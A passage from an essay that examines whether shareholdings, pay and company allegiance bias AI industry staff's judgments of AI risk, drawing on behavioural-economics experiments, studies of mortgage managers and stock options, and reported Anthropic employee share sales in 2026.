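A person can also be too optimistic about her work without any motive to be. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, pointed out that people who choose the option they think most likely to succeed will tend to choose one they have overrated. Suppose five methods for controlling AI each have a 50 per cent chance of working, and a researcher puts their chances at 35, 45, 50, 55 and 65 per cent. Her estimates are right on average, but she works on the method she rated at 65, so she is 15 points too hopeful about her own project. A colleague with different errors picks another method, and each thinks the other chose a worse one. In *Skill or Luck?*, Van den Steen used the same mechanism to explain why the members of a group might each think they are the best.

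The same argument applies to the choice of employer. An engineer who joins the company she considers most careful has probably overestimated how careful it is, and so have the colleagues who chose it for the same reason. Every AI company could then be full of people who sincerely believe theirs is the responsible one, even if none of them owned shares. The argument depends on people starting with different opinions and not learning from each other's choices. If the engineer took other people's refusals to join as a sign that they knew something she didn't, she would lower her estimate and much of the effect would disappear.

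Pay affects this selection because people who are more worried about AI want higher pay to take the job. Economists call the extra wages that workers demand for taking risks "compensating differentials", and Econlib's *Job Safety* traces the idea back to Adam Smith. Suppose the people qualified for an AI job put the risk of catastrophe anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent, spread evenly, so that their average estimate is 25 per cent. If low pay attracts only those below 10 per cent, the staff average 5 per cent. If high pay attracts everyone below 30 per cent, they average 15 per cent. Both workforces are more optimistic than the pool they came from, but the better-paid one's average estimate is three times as high as the other's.

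Higher pay thus attracts more worried staff, but may make them less worried once they have the job. If three years of high pay lowered their risk estimates by a third, the high-paid staff would average 10 per cent, still twice as high as the low-paid staff. Someone who surveyed the two companies once would find the better-paid staff more worried and might conclude that money doesn't corrupt judgment, even though high pay had lowered the estimates of everyone who received it.

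Yearly surveys that begin before the job offer could separate the two effects, but only if researchers kept surveying people after they left. If everyone with an estimate above 20 per cent resigned from the high-paying company, the average among those who stayed would fall from 15 to 10 per cent even if nobody changed their mind. The economist Kip Viscusi found a similar pattern in dangerous industries, according to *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*. Workers took jobs without fully understanding the risks, learned about them at work, and quit if the wage no longer seemed enough.

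A jump in the share price would offer a cleaner comparison. Engineers hired just before the jump would own shares worth far more than those of engineers hired just after it, but both groups would see much the same evidence about AI from then on. If their estimates of AI risk matched when they joined and the richer group's then fell further, neither selection nor learning could explain the difference. The money might keep some worried engineers from leaving, but that would raise the richer group's average.

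The example also assumes that worry puts people off the job. Some people join AI companies because they are worried and hope to make the technology safer. If pay matters little to them, a rise in pay would mostly bring in people who worry less, and average worry would fall. Economists also disagree about how much extra pay dangerous work brings. *Risk without reward* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, presents the case of the economist Peter Dorman, who has argued for decades that standard estimates are badly wrong. Dorman recalled that every economist who reviewed his paper thought he had it backwards. In their view, the usual estimates were too low because they left out differences in workers' productivity.

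### What an interested person's word is worth

When a person has a financial stake in a system being judged safe, his saying "safe" should change a listener's mind less than his saying "unsafe", as in the earlier case of the expert with a large shareholding. To work out how much "safe" should change her mind, the listener divides the rate at which he calls safe systems safe by the rate at which he calls unsafe systems safe. She then multiplies her odds that the system is safe by the result.

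Suppose a listener starts out thinking a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An independent assessor says "safe" in 80 per cent of safe cases and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, so hearing "safe" from her multiplies the odds of safety by 4 and raises the listener's confidence to 80 per cent. An assessor with a stake in the outcome says "safe" in 95 per cent of safe cases and 70 per cent of unsafe ones, so hearing it from him multiplies the odds by only about 1.36 and raises confidence to about 58 per cent. Hearing "unsafe" should lower confidence in the system's safety to about 14 per cent if it comes from him, compared with 20 per cent if it comes from her.

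Five assessors with a stake in the answer who all said "safe" would together be slightly stronger evidence than one independent assessor, provided their mistakes were unrelated. Colleagues' mistakes are rarely unrelated, because colleagues see the same information and have the same employer. If Bénabou is right, one person's denial also makes the next person's more likely. A fifth optimist from the same company should therefore add very little evidence.

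How heavily to discount an insider's word also depends on the question. Kunda's work implies that an interested assessor will find it harder to say "safe" when the evidence of danger is plain. If he says "safe" in only 30 per cent of unsafe cases, his verdict should raise a listener's confidence to 76 per cent, almost as high as the independent assessor's would. A test result that outsiders can repeat therefore needs a much smaller discount than a forecast about the next decade. Nobody has measured these rates for AI staff, so a listener may discount too much or too little. If the insider is as reliable as the independent assessor, a listener who stops at 58 per cent has too little confidence in the verdict.

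### Bankruptcy and extinction

Some writers on AI safety argue that financial incentives can favour dangerous choices even if pay changes no one's beliefs. A company cannot lose more than everything it has, so in purely financial terms destroying the world is no worse for it than going bankrupt. Suppose it can either release a system with a 5 per cent chance of ending the world or wait and face a 20 per cent chance of bankruptcy. If it considers only its finances, it should release the system, even if everyone involved knows the exact risk.

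The obvious objection is that staff and owners would die too, along with their families. Large investors also have a financial reason to avoid catastrophe. If Anthropic went bankrupt, Amazon would lose its stake in the company, but if Anthropic's technology destroyed the world, Amazon would lose everything it owns. The two outcomes are financially equal only for people whose wealth is all in one company, such as a founder or an employee waiting for shares to vest. Anthropic's founders are close to that position, and they also control the company.

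AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, answers the first objection by arguing that a person's own share of the harm can be small compared with what they gain. In one example, someone must decide whether to release the largest AI model yet. They think there is a 1 per cent chance that it is the dangerous one, and cancelling the release would badly damage their career. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as about their career. By their own values, the expected loss from the release is therefore less than a tenth of a career, so they go ahead. If cancelling would lose them half their career, they would do it only if they valued humanity's future at more than 50 careers. The harm may also be decades away, and people commonly care less about strangers in the future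 than about themselves now.

Competition makes her even less likely to cancel. If there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival would release an equally dangerous system anyway, cancelling removes only a tenth of the risk, so she would cancel only if she valued humanity's future at more than 500 times her career.

The first part of this reply is weaker than it looks. Many parents would give up a good job to spare their children a 1 per cent chance of death, and they would cancel the release for their children's sake alone. The reply therefore depends heavily on competition, which is a better excuse for one engineer among thousands than for the head of a leading company, whose decision could change what rivals do. The competition argument is also very convenient to believe, because it is easy to justify, the believer loses little if it is wrong, and a researcher can hold it however high she puts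 the chance of catastrophe.

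## Laboratory experiments on roles, pay and private judgment

Engineers choose to work at AI companies, so self-selection could explain any difference in optimism between them and outsiders. Laboratory experiments can rule this out by randomly assigning people to opposite sides, giving everyone the same evidence and asking what they privately think. Experimenters can also pay for accuracy, which gives participants a financial reason to report what they believe rather than repeat their side's position. The experiments below did not involve AI, but they can show whether a stake changes private judgment, and some separate the effect of being paid from the effect of being on a side.

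### Auditors and agents

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, reported three experiments. The first used 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, with an average of five years' experience. Each auditor read five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one case, a company had paid $200 million for one of the worst teams in American football, which would probably never make money, and had recorded the purchase as an asset worth $212 million. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them to check its books, and the other half that an outside investor had hired them to appraise the company. Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor.

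The difference is less than half an extra approval per auditor over the five cases, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100. When the auditors gave their own figures for the accounts, those working for the company again favoured it, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. On the other hand, the client was imaginary and nobody asked the auditors to justify their answers. They also had unusual reasons to be careful, since their consent forms carried the title "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

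The second experiment tested whether money caused the bias. The researchers recruited 112 people, mostly in their twenties, and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The buyer and seller negotiated over a company called E-Settle, and all four people had the same information about it. Each agent first advised their client in a report that both clients saw. Each agent also gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and was told to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of that figure.

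Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The $3 reward did not make their valuations converge.

The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million by which the price moved in their client's favour, so a sale at $15 million would have earned either agent $10.50. The rest received $3 and whatever "future business" their client chose to give them afterwards, up to $10. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private valuations. Even agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing if their client did well, leaned towards their client's side.

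Pay did affect what agents told their clients. About half of those on a flat fee or a share of the price endorsed their client's valuation unchanged, but only 17 per cent of those hoping for future business did. Most of the others told their clients to be bolder, perhaps to look useful. In this experiment, pay mainly led agents to say things strategically, while being on a side came closer to changing what they believed.

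That result comes from only about nine agents for each combination of side and pay scheme, and their valuations varied widely. A rough calculation from the reported spread suggests that the test could reliably detect an effect of a pay scheme only if it doubled the gap between the two sides. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people can become biased without being paid for it, but weak evidence that pay adds nothing.

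In the third experiment every agent received a flat $9, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them exchanging paperwork, and some first spent a few minutes chatting about their home towns and hobbies. The two sides again gave different private valuations. Agents who never met their clients were biased by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

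After both experiments the agents estimated how far their role had pushed their valuation up or down.

| Private valuations, in $ millions | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents | 17.6 | 16.5 |
| Buyers' agents | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Midpoint between the two sides | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| Sellers' agents' distance from the experts' 14 | +3.6 | +2.5 |
| How far sellers' agents thought their role had moved them | +0.9 | +1.1 |
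| Buyers' agents' distance from the experts' 14 | −4.2 | −2.7 |
| How far buyers' agents thought their role had moved them | −0.1 | −0.6 |

Agents knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. An AI researcher who admits to "a bit of bias" and corrects for it may therefore correct far too little.

The agents could also bet on their accuracy, earning $6 if their valuation fell within $1.5 million of the experts' and nothing if it missed, instead of $3 for landing in a wider range. In the third experiment 57 per cent took the bet, but only 25 per cent were that close. This is not necessarily overconfidence, because the bet pays more on average whenever someone thinks the narrow range is more than half as likely as the wide one, so an agent could sensibly take it while expecting to lose. More tellingly, the agents who bet were not reliably the accurate ones. Agents'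 choices about whether to bet were right 57 per cent of the time, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

The midpoints in the table are very close to the experts' figure because the two sides erred in opposite directions by similar amounts. A buyer who heard one agent from each side could have averaged their estimates and come close to that figure, but a buyer who heard only sellers' agents would have overpaid by millions. On AI risk, most of the people who know the newest systems are on the same side.

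Moore and colleagues acknowledged that the agents may simply have wanted their private valuations to match what they had just told their clients, without really changing their minds about the company. This distinction may matter less for AI staff, who also have public positions to stay consistent with.

### Taking sides before or after reading the evidence

An earlier experiment, reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), helps to show when the bias arises. Pairs of students received 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both knew that they had the same material and that a Texas judge had already decided the case from it. They guessed the judge's award, with a small payment for accuracy, and said what settlement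 they thought was fair. Then they tried to agree on a settlement, knowing that delay would cost them both money and that the judge's award would apply if they failed.

When pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony, the motorcyclist's guess at the award averaged about $18,500 more than the driver's, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6 per cent failed to settle. Both groups had the same facts and interests by the time they bargained, so most of the bias must have come from reading the testimony with a side already in mind.

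Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and got results largely in line with the original. Legal training doesn't seem to prevent this bias. Stark and Milyavsky assigned 468 students at twelve American law schools to represent one side of a personal injury case. They noted that earlier studies had found both lawyers and law students prone to self-serving judgments of fairness in such roles. Outside the laboratory, Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, linked similar biases to breakdowns in American teachers' pay negotiations.

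An engineer who studied the arguments about AI risk before any company offered her a job is like the students who read before learning their side, while one who first meets those arguments as an employee is like the students who already knew their side. But most of the evidence about the newest systems reaches staff only after they have joined, so even a careful engineer will read much of it as an employee.

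Debating competitions offer a harder test, because experienced debaters are used to arguing for positions they don't hold. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international competitions that assign each team a side at random. They asked debaters to judge facts relevant to the motion and paid them for accurate answers. Debaters leaned towards facts that helped their assigned side and became more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in similar laboratory studies, but they persisted after debaters had heard the other side's arguments for an hour, and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

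These debaters had no shares, salary or client, only a side they expected to defend in front of other people. AI staff also defend a side whenever they explain their work to journalists, friends or recruits, so they have many opportunities to persuade themselves.

### Commissions and excuses

Payment can still bias people when they have room to justify the paid answer. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), by Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, advisers chose which of two investments to recommend to a client and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. Advisers who learned about the commission before comparing the investments recommended the paid option more often than those who compared them first. The commission had much less influence when the paid option was plainly worse, because advisers could not easily justify recommending it. This fits the result with the mock litigants and Kunda's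 view that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it.

In *Persistent bias in advice-giving* (2016), Chen and Gesche tested whether advisers stay biased after a payment stops. Advisers chose among three gambles on behalf of clients who knew nothing about the odds. One gamble was so risky that only someone who enjoys risk should have wanted it. Chen and Gesche offered some advisers a small bonus for recommending it, and more than half of those advisers did, compared with almost nobody in a control group. All the advisers then chose a gamble for themselves and advised a second client, with no bonus either time.

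The earlier bonus still influenced the advisers. Chen and Gesche reported in their plain-language summary, *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice* (2016), that slightly under 10 per cent of the control group chose the risky gamble for themselves, and that advisers who had been offered the bonus were almost three times as likely to do so. These advisers also recommended it to the second client up to six times as often as the control group, according to the paper.

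Chen and Gesche think the advisers were protecting their self-image. If an adviser recommends the risky gamble for a bonus and then avoids it once the bonus is gone, she shows herself that she can be bought. To avoid that conclusion, she can decide that the gamble was good all along, then choose it and recommend it again with a clear conscience.

The bonus raised recommendations of the risky gamble by at least 50 percentage points, but raised advisers' own choice of it by only about 17. If advisers' own choices reflect their beliefs, perhaps a third of the bonus's effect came from changed beliefs and the rest from strategic statements. This split is approximate, since some advisers may have chosen the gamble themselves to look consistent.

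If this carries over to AI, an employee who sells all her shares may keep defending the judgments she made while she owned them. A founder who has told investors for years that the danger is manageable has more past advice to defend than someone who made one recommendation in a laboratory. But the experiment covered a single session, so it cannot show how long the effect lasts.

### What ownership does

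*Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas, 2021) compared how people reacted to the same news about goods they owned and goods they didn't. Good news made owners more optimistic than non-owners, and bad news made them more pessimistic. People's beliefs about goods they didn't own were close to what the rules of probability imply, but they read too much into news about goods they owned. The researchers attributed this to people paying more attention to information about things they own.

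This result counts against the simplest version of the charge, that owning shares makes people ignore bad news. If AI staff behave like these owners, a serious accident at their own company should make them more pessimistic about it than outsiders are. A run of good results, which is what shareholders in a fast-growing company mostly see, should make them more optimistic than outsiders, but that optimism could reverse quickly after bad news.

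But the news in these experiments was plainly good or bad for the owner, while evidence about AI risk is often both. A test showing that a new model can find serious security flaws by itself is alarming, but it also suggests that customers will pay for the model. Owners who overreact to that news may become more optimistic about their shares without learning anything about the risk.

### Colleagues who punish misplaced trust

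Not every experiment found that a friendly relationship overrides professional judgment. Bazerman and two co-authors wrote in 1997 that it was psychologically impossible for auditors to stay objective under existing arrangements. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* (King, 2000) tested that claim with 44 pairs of university students.

In each pair, one student played a manager who could steal about 48, 70 or 88 per cent of an investor's money. The other played an auditor on a flat fee, who had to predict how much the manager would steal. An auditor who expected more theft paid for a more thorough audit, which was more likely to catch it. An auditor who missed a theft might have to pay damages, but learned whether they owed any only at the end of the session, just as real auditors are sued years after an audit.

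In half the pairs, the manager could send the auditor messages and could build a good reputation in the first five rounds. Neither committed the manager to anything, so an auditor who cared only about money should have ignored both. Auditors still trusted these managers more, and the managers took advantage by stealing more.

King then added pressure from other auditors. In half the sessions, the auditors met each other during the instructions and learned that the group would find out at the end who had incurred the highest damages. Payments stayed the same. Auditors in these sessions trusted managers less, and the bias from the friendly messages disappeared.

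The result shows that the bias is not inevitable, but the experiment had only eleven pairs in each version of the game. King also measured how much auditors trusted a manager, rather than what they privately believed when paid only for accuracy. Group pressure reduced the bias because the group embarrassed people for being too trusting. A group that embarrassed people for being too suspicious might have made it worse, as in Bénabou's model of denial that spreads between colleagues. An AI company could therefore offset some of the bias that comes from working there if its staff lose face for missing a danger, or add to it if they lose face for delaying a release.

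### From nine dollars to a fortune

Anthropic employees' average stake at the listing price was roughly five million times the $9 that Moore and colleagues paid an agent. The laboratory results could underestimate or overestimate the effect of such sums.

The strongest reason to expect a larger effect at AI companies is that staff are exposed to the incentives for much longer. The agents had known about E-Settle for less than an afternoon, while an engineer may spend years among colleagues who share her stake, defending her work and making small decisions that she must later justify. The participants also had advantages that AI staff lack, since an experimenter told them to be impartial and promised to check their answers against an expert figure the same day. Nobody can check a forecast about the next decade of AI that soon, and few people are paid for getting one right.

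There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. The participants had no earlier opinion about E-Settle or the motorcycle accident, so the side they were assigned could shape their whole view. Many AI researchers held views on risk long before they had shares, and they regularly meet informed critics. Real professionals who mislead people risk their reputations and sometimes prosecution. Moore and colleagues considered the lack of such threats perhaps the most serious limit on their study. The effects also seemed weaker in people with experience. They were smaller in practised debaters than in laboratory volunteers, and the auditors differed by only 8 percentage points.

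Larger sums might even produce less self-deception. Moore and colleagues suggested that money had little influence on private valuations because it gave agents an obvious excuse. Someone who can say "I did it for the money" doesn't need to believe in what she did. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable. The students paid $1 later said they had enjoyed the task more than those paid $20 did. By the same reasoning, a very well paid engineer might admit to herself that her work is dangerous, while a modestly paid colleague would need to think it was safe.

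A large replication gives some reason to doubt this explanation. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues at 39 laboratories had students write essays against their own opinions. The students' opinions moved towards what they had written, but no further when they felt free to refuse, although the theory behind the 1959 result predicts a larger shift in that case. The replication supports the idea that arguing a case changes minds, but weakens the idea that an outside excuse such as high pay prevents it.

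Participants in these experiments could earn at most a few dollars from being biased, so the results can't show whether a founder's billions distort judgment more than an engineer's millions. They do suggest that some bias would remain without the money, since an employee with no shares, a government adviser who has championed AI for years, and a researcher at an institute that campaigns against it would all still be on one side of the debate.

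A comparison between companies could test whether allegiance or money has more effect on optimism. Google DeepMind's staff hold shares whose value depends far less on frontier AI than that of Anthropic's shares, but their allegiance to the people building it is just as strong. If allegiance matters more, people who joined the two companies with similar views should become optimistic at about the same rate, whereas if money matters more, those at Anthropic should become optimistic faster.

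## What people with a stake did with their own money

In the laboratory experiments, nobody could gain more than a few dollars by being biased. Outside the laboratory, people have had fortunes at stake, but researchers can rarely choose who gets them. Instead, they infer people's beliefs from how those people use their own money or careers, and call these revealed beliefs. A banker can tell clients that house prices are safe without believing it and lose nothing that day, but if he then buys a second house at the top of the market, he probably does believe it.

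People's trades show what they believe only when the value of what they buy or sell depends on whether the belief is true. Buying or selling a house is a good test of someone's views on house prices, but trading shares in an AI company is a much poorer test of their views on AI risk.

### Mortgage managers and their own homes

After the American housing crash, many people suspected that bankers had known how bad the market was and had kept selling mortgage investments for the bonuses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by using public records to see which homes such bankers bought and sold from 2000 to 2010. They selected 400 managers who dealt in mortgages from the people registered for a 2006 conference in Las Vegas on securitisation, the business of bundling loans into investments. Most were vice presidents or managing directors at banks,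 lenders and investment funds. The researchers chose the middle ranks because these people priced the investments and so worked closest to the housing market.

House prices in twenty large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 per cent. To test whether the managers saw the fall coming, the study compared them with two similar groups who had no inside knowledge of housing. One was 400 analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders, worked for the same kinds of firm as the managers, and also earned more during the boom. The other was 400 lawyers who did not practise property law, matched to the managers by age and place of work.

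Between 2004 and 2006, the managers sold homes no more often than the analysts or lawyers did. Managers who expected a crash might still have kept their homes, because moving is expensive and nobody can date a crash exactly, but they could have avoided buying more property. In 2005 the managers made about 12 purchases of second homes or more expensive replacements per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes, the gap with the analysts was still nearly 7 per 100, which would rarely happen by chance. The gap with the lawyers was about 4 per 100 and could have been due to chance, as could the gaps in 2004 and 2006.

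The managers did worse with their money too. The researchers compared each person's return with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned at the start of 2000 and never trading again. All three groups would have done better by not trading, but trading lowered the managers' returns by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts'. Among the managers, it lowered the returns of those who sold mortgage investments by about 6 points more than the returns of those who bought them. If the sellers had secretly known the truth about the housing market, we would expect them to have lost the least on their own homes.

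Cheng and colleagues could not see everything the managers owned. A manager might have bought a house and also bet against housing, for instance by short selling homebuilders' shares to profit if they fell. The researchers thought such hedges were unlikely to explain the results, because bets against house prices were hard to find and homebuilders' shares track the value of any one house only loosely. The managers also borrowed about the same share of the purchase price as everyone else. They showed no preference for states where a lender cannot pursue a defaulting owner for more than the house, though someone expecting to default would prefer those states.

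The managers probably didn't have subprime mortgages, which lenders gave to people with poor credit, so we can learn little from their homes about what they thought of those loans. Cheng said in Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew* that the managers may have seen trouble in subprime loans and still missed the wider crash. He and his colleagues also acknowledged that someone who weighed all the available evidence perfectly might not have spotted the bubble.

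So the managers' public confidence in housing was probably sincere, and it lost them money. It is less clear why they were confident. People who love property may choose to work in mortgages. In a shorter article, Cheng, Raina and Xiong suggested that firms may even prefer over-optimistic staff because they cost less to motivate. The yearly figures are weak evidence against these explanations, because they show that the managers had not always been keener on property than the analysts. In 2000 the two groups bought extra or more expensive homes at almost the same rate, and the gap opened later.

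But the managers' incomes also rose faster, by 37 per cent from the early 2000s to the boom, against 16 per cent for the analysts. Managers paid about 3.4 times their income for a home in the boom, slightly more than before, which suggests they didn't see the extra money as temporary. That fits optimism about their own careers as well as about houses. The conference list also left out anyone who had become worried and quit before January 2006, just as an AI company's staff list leaves out people who became worried and quit.

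### Shares handed out at random

For *Valuing Peace* (2019), Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo ran a field experiment before Israel's 2015 election. They gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian shares and paid them to trade for up to seven weeks, without sending any political messages. These voters became more likely than similar voters without shares to choose parties that supported the peace process, and less opposed to making concessions for peace.

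One vote could not move the value of anyone's shares, so the voters had no financial reason to change sides, just as a single engineer gains nothing by being optimistic about AI. Jha and Shayo thought that following the market had made people more aware of what conflict costs the whole economy. Random assignment rules out self-selection, so owning shares caused the change in belief, but the change may be closer to learning than to motivated reasoning, since the owners paid more attention to a danger that threatened their shares.

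AI shares might have a similar effect, but it could run in two directions. A shareholder may worry more about an accident that would ruin the company, but also dislike a pause in the name of safety that would cut its growth. The Israeli shareholders' financial incentive ran only toward peace, because peace was good for business. An AI engineer's stake is also far larger than these voters' small portfolios, and she helped build the company she partly owns.

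### Bets inside Google and advice on Wall Street

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, 2015) examines internal markets at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed firm. Employees traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, such as a product launching on time, so the price of a contract worked as a forecast. The prices were more accurate than the firms' own expert forecasters, but Google's were too optimistic, because outcomes that were good for the company happened less often than the prices implied. This bias shrank over time, and more experienced traders bet against it.

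An earlier paper by the same two economists and Justin Wolfers found that newly hired staff tended to bet on the optimistic side. This fits self-selection, since they had spent little time at Google and had probably joined because they thought well of it. But staff were also more optimistic on days when Google's shares were rising. Self-selection cannot explain that, because a company's workforce hardly changes from one day to the next. Something about the rising price made the same people more hopeful, perhaps by improving their mood or because they read too much into good news.

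The bias probably shrank because these forecasts covered weeks or months, so the staff soon learned whether they had been right. The bettors played for small prizes and had little to lose, but they had no boss or journalist to please. People who forecast catastrophe can't learn from their results in the same way, because nobody can check those forecasts until it is too late to act on them.

Stock analysts risk their reputation more than their money, and the evidence suggests that their stake has a stronger effect on what they say. When a company first sells shares to the public, a bank called the underwriter handles the sale, and its analysts then often advise clients on whether to buy. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999) compared this advice with that of analysts at other banks. Shares recommended by the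 underwriter's analysts did worse afterwards than shares recommended by unconnected analysts. Investors discounted the underwriters' advice, but not by enough to reflect this difference.

An analyst who praises a bad share may be lying to please her bank, or she may have convinced herself that it is good. She may also be making an honest mistake of the kind Van den Steen described for people choosing between projects. A company about to list tends to hire the bank that thinks most highly of it, which tends to be the one that overrated it. Later share prices can show that the advice was bad, but to learn whether the analyst believed it, one would have to see what she bought for herself.

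### Do stock options attract optimists?

Companies often give stock options even to staff too junior to affect the share price. Paul Oyer and Scott Schaefer (2005), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, tested three explanations by comparing their predictions with the sizes of the grants. They rejected the idea that options make middle managers work harder. The data were consistent with the other two explanations, that options may keep people from leaving and may attract applicants who expect the share price to rise.

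Suppose a company offers $90,000 in salary plus options that cost it $10,000, while a rival offers $100,000 in cash. An applicant who expects the shares to soar might value the options at $15,000 and take the job, while one who expects them to stagnate might value them at $4,000 and go to the rival. The first company then hires the optimist without having changed either applicant's beliefs.

*Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation*, by Nittai Bergman and Dirk Jenter (2007), argues that a company with publicly traded shares gains from paying optimistic staff in options only if they prefer options to ordinary shares or if the shares are overpriced. Otherwise, an optimist could take a rival employer's cash and buy the shares herself. Consistent with this, the paper found that companies gave more options to ordinary staff when those staff were likely to be too optimistic about the shares.

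The objection hardly applied to Anthropic before it listed in November 2026. Engineers who wanted shares had few ways to get them except by working there, so its pay should have been especially attractive to people who believed it would grow. Now that anybody can buy the shares, this sorting should weaken. Neither pair of economists asked the same people what they believed before and after they took the job. They inferred optimism from pay, so they can't tell whether staff were optimistic when they arrived or became so later. The sorting also selects for optimism about the company's share price rather than about AI risk.

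### Anthropic staff as sellers

There is similar evidence from AI companies, but less of it than for the mortgage managers. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reported that Anthropic's February 2026 tender offer was open to current and former staff with at least a year's service. Outside investors were ready to spend up to $6 billion. According to onvista's *Anthropic beendet Verkaufsrunde* (2026), a German summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the buyers got fewer shares than they wanted because staff were reluctant to sell.

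Most of these people had nearly all their wealth in one company, so it would have been prudent to sell some of it. But the price was out of date by the time the sale closed, so keeping so much was not necessarily a sign of strong faith in Anthropic. Investors had agreed the price in February, and onvista noted that Anthropic put its annualised revenue at $19 billion in March and at more than $30 billion soon afterwards. Staff also expected a listing that year. A person could see that the shares were worth more than the offer without having any view about the dangers of AI. The shares fetched 3.2 times the offer price at the listing in November.

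Much less is public about what staff have done since. Employees could sell up to a tenth of their locked shares from the first day of trading, and the law does not require them to report those sales. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) counted eight officers and directors who must report their trades to the regulator, and none had reported selling on the open market by 26 November. One director, Chris Liddell, had bought 60,240 shares at the offer price, for about $5 million. The founders' own sales at the listing were too small a part of their holdings to show that they had lost confidence in the company.

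On 27 November Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, sold 830,000 shares, which he had acquired through options, for about $75 million. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) CFO Krishna Rao Sells 830,000 Shares of Company Stock* put this at 29 per cent of his holding. That percentage may overstate how much of his stake he sold, because it counts only shares he held directly and leaves out any options he had yet to exercise. He had no trading plan fixed in advance, according to the German report *Anthropic Aktie*, so he presumably chose the day himself. The shares closed at $110.76 on 1 December, and waiting those two trading days would have earned him about $17 million more.

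Taxes make these decisions even harder to interpret. An American who exercises ordinary stock options owes income tax on the gain at once, and in California the tax can be about half the gain. Many people therefore sell some shares to pay it. The tax on any further rise is usually lower if they wait a year to sell, which encourages them to hold the rest. Limits on sales can also hide how much people wanted to sell, since someone allowed to sell a tenth of her shares may have wanted to sell half. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* quoted an analyst who warned of "a major wave of shares hitting the market", and staff who expected that wave also had a reason to sell before it.

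Cheng and colleagues studied home transactions because people may hold their employer's shares out of loyalty, which isn't a factor when they buy or sell a house. All the evidence on people in AI comes from employer shares, so loyalty may affect it.

### What a decision to hold can reveal

Even a perfect record of every trade wouldn't show how likely people think it is that AI will kill everyone. Suppose an engineer puts that chance at p. If it doesn't happen, her shares will be worth S, and the cash she could get for them now will be worth C. Neither is worth anything to her if everyone dies, so holding is worth (1 − p) × S and selling is worth (1 − p) × C. She should hold whenever S is larger than C, whatever p is. Given the same S and C, an engineer who puts the chance of extinction at 60 per cent would make the same choice as a colleague who puts it at 1 per cent.

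A government ban is different, because cash keeps its value if the shares collapse. Suppose a shareholder can sell at $83 a share, and expects each share to be worth $150 if the work continues and $20 if governments halt it. Leaving aside any dislike of risk, she should keep her shares unless she thinks the chance of a halt is above about 52 per cent. Holding is therefore only weak evidence of what she expects from regulators, since she could think a halt is as likely as not and still hold.

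Elon Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI systems. He sold no shares when SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026. Bourgi's *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s record $85.7B IPO* quotes his promise not to sell any later. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may want to keep control of his company, and his decision to keep the shares doesn't show which.

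How people save might reveal more. Someone who expects the world to end within ten years has little reason to pay into a pension. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied this idea to whole markets. They argued that if investors expected AI soon either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich, they would save less, and long-term interest rates after inflation would be high. Those rates were not high at the time, so they concluded that markets expected neither outcome soon. Comparing the pension contributions of AI staff with those of engineers elsewhere would be interesting but similarly ambiguous, because an engineer who expects a catastrophe and one who expects to be a millionaire by forty may both stop saving.

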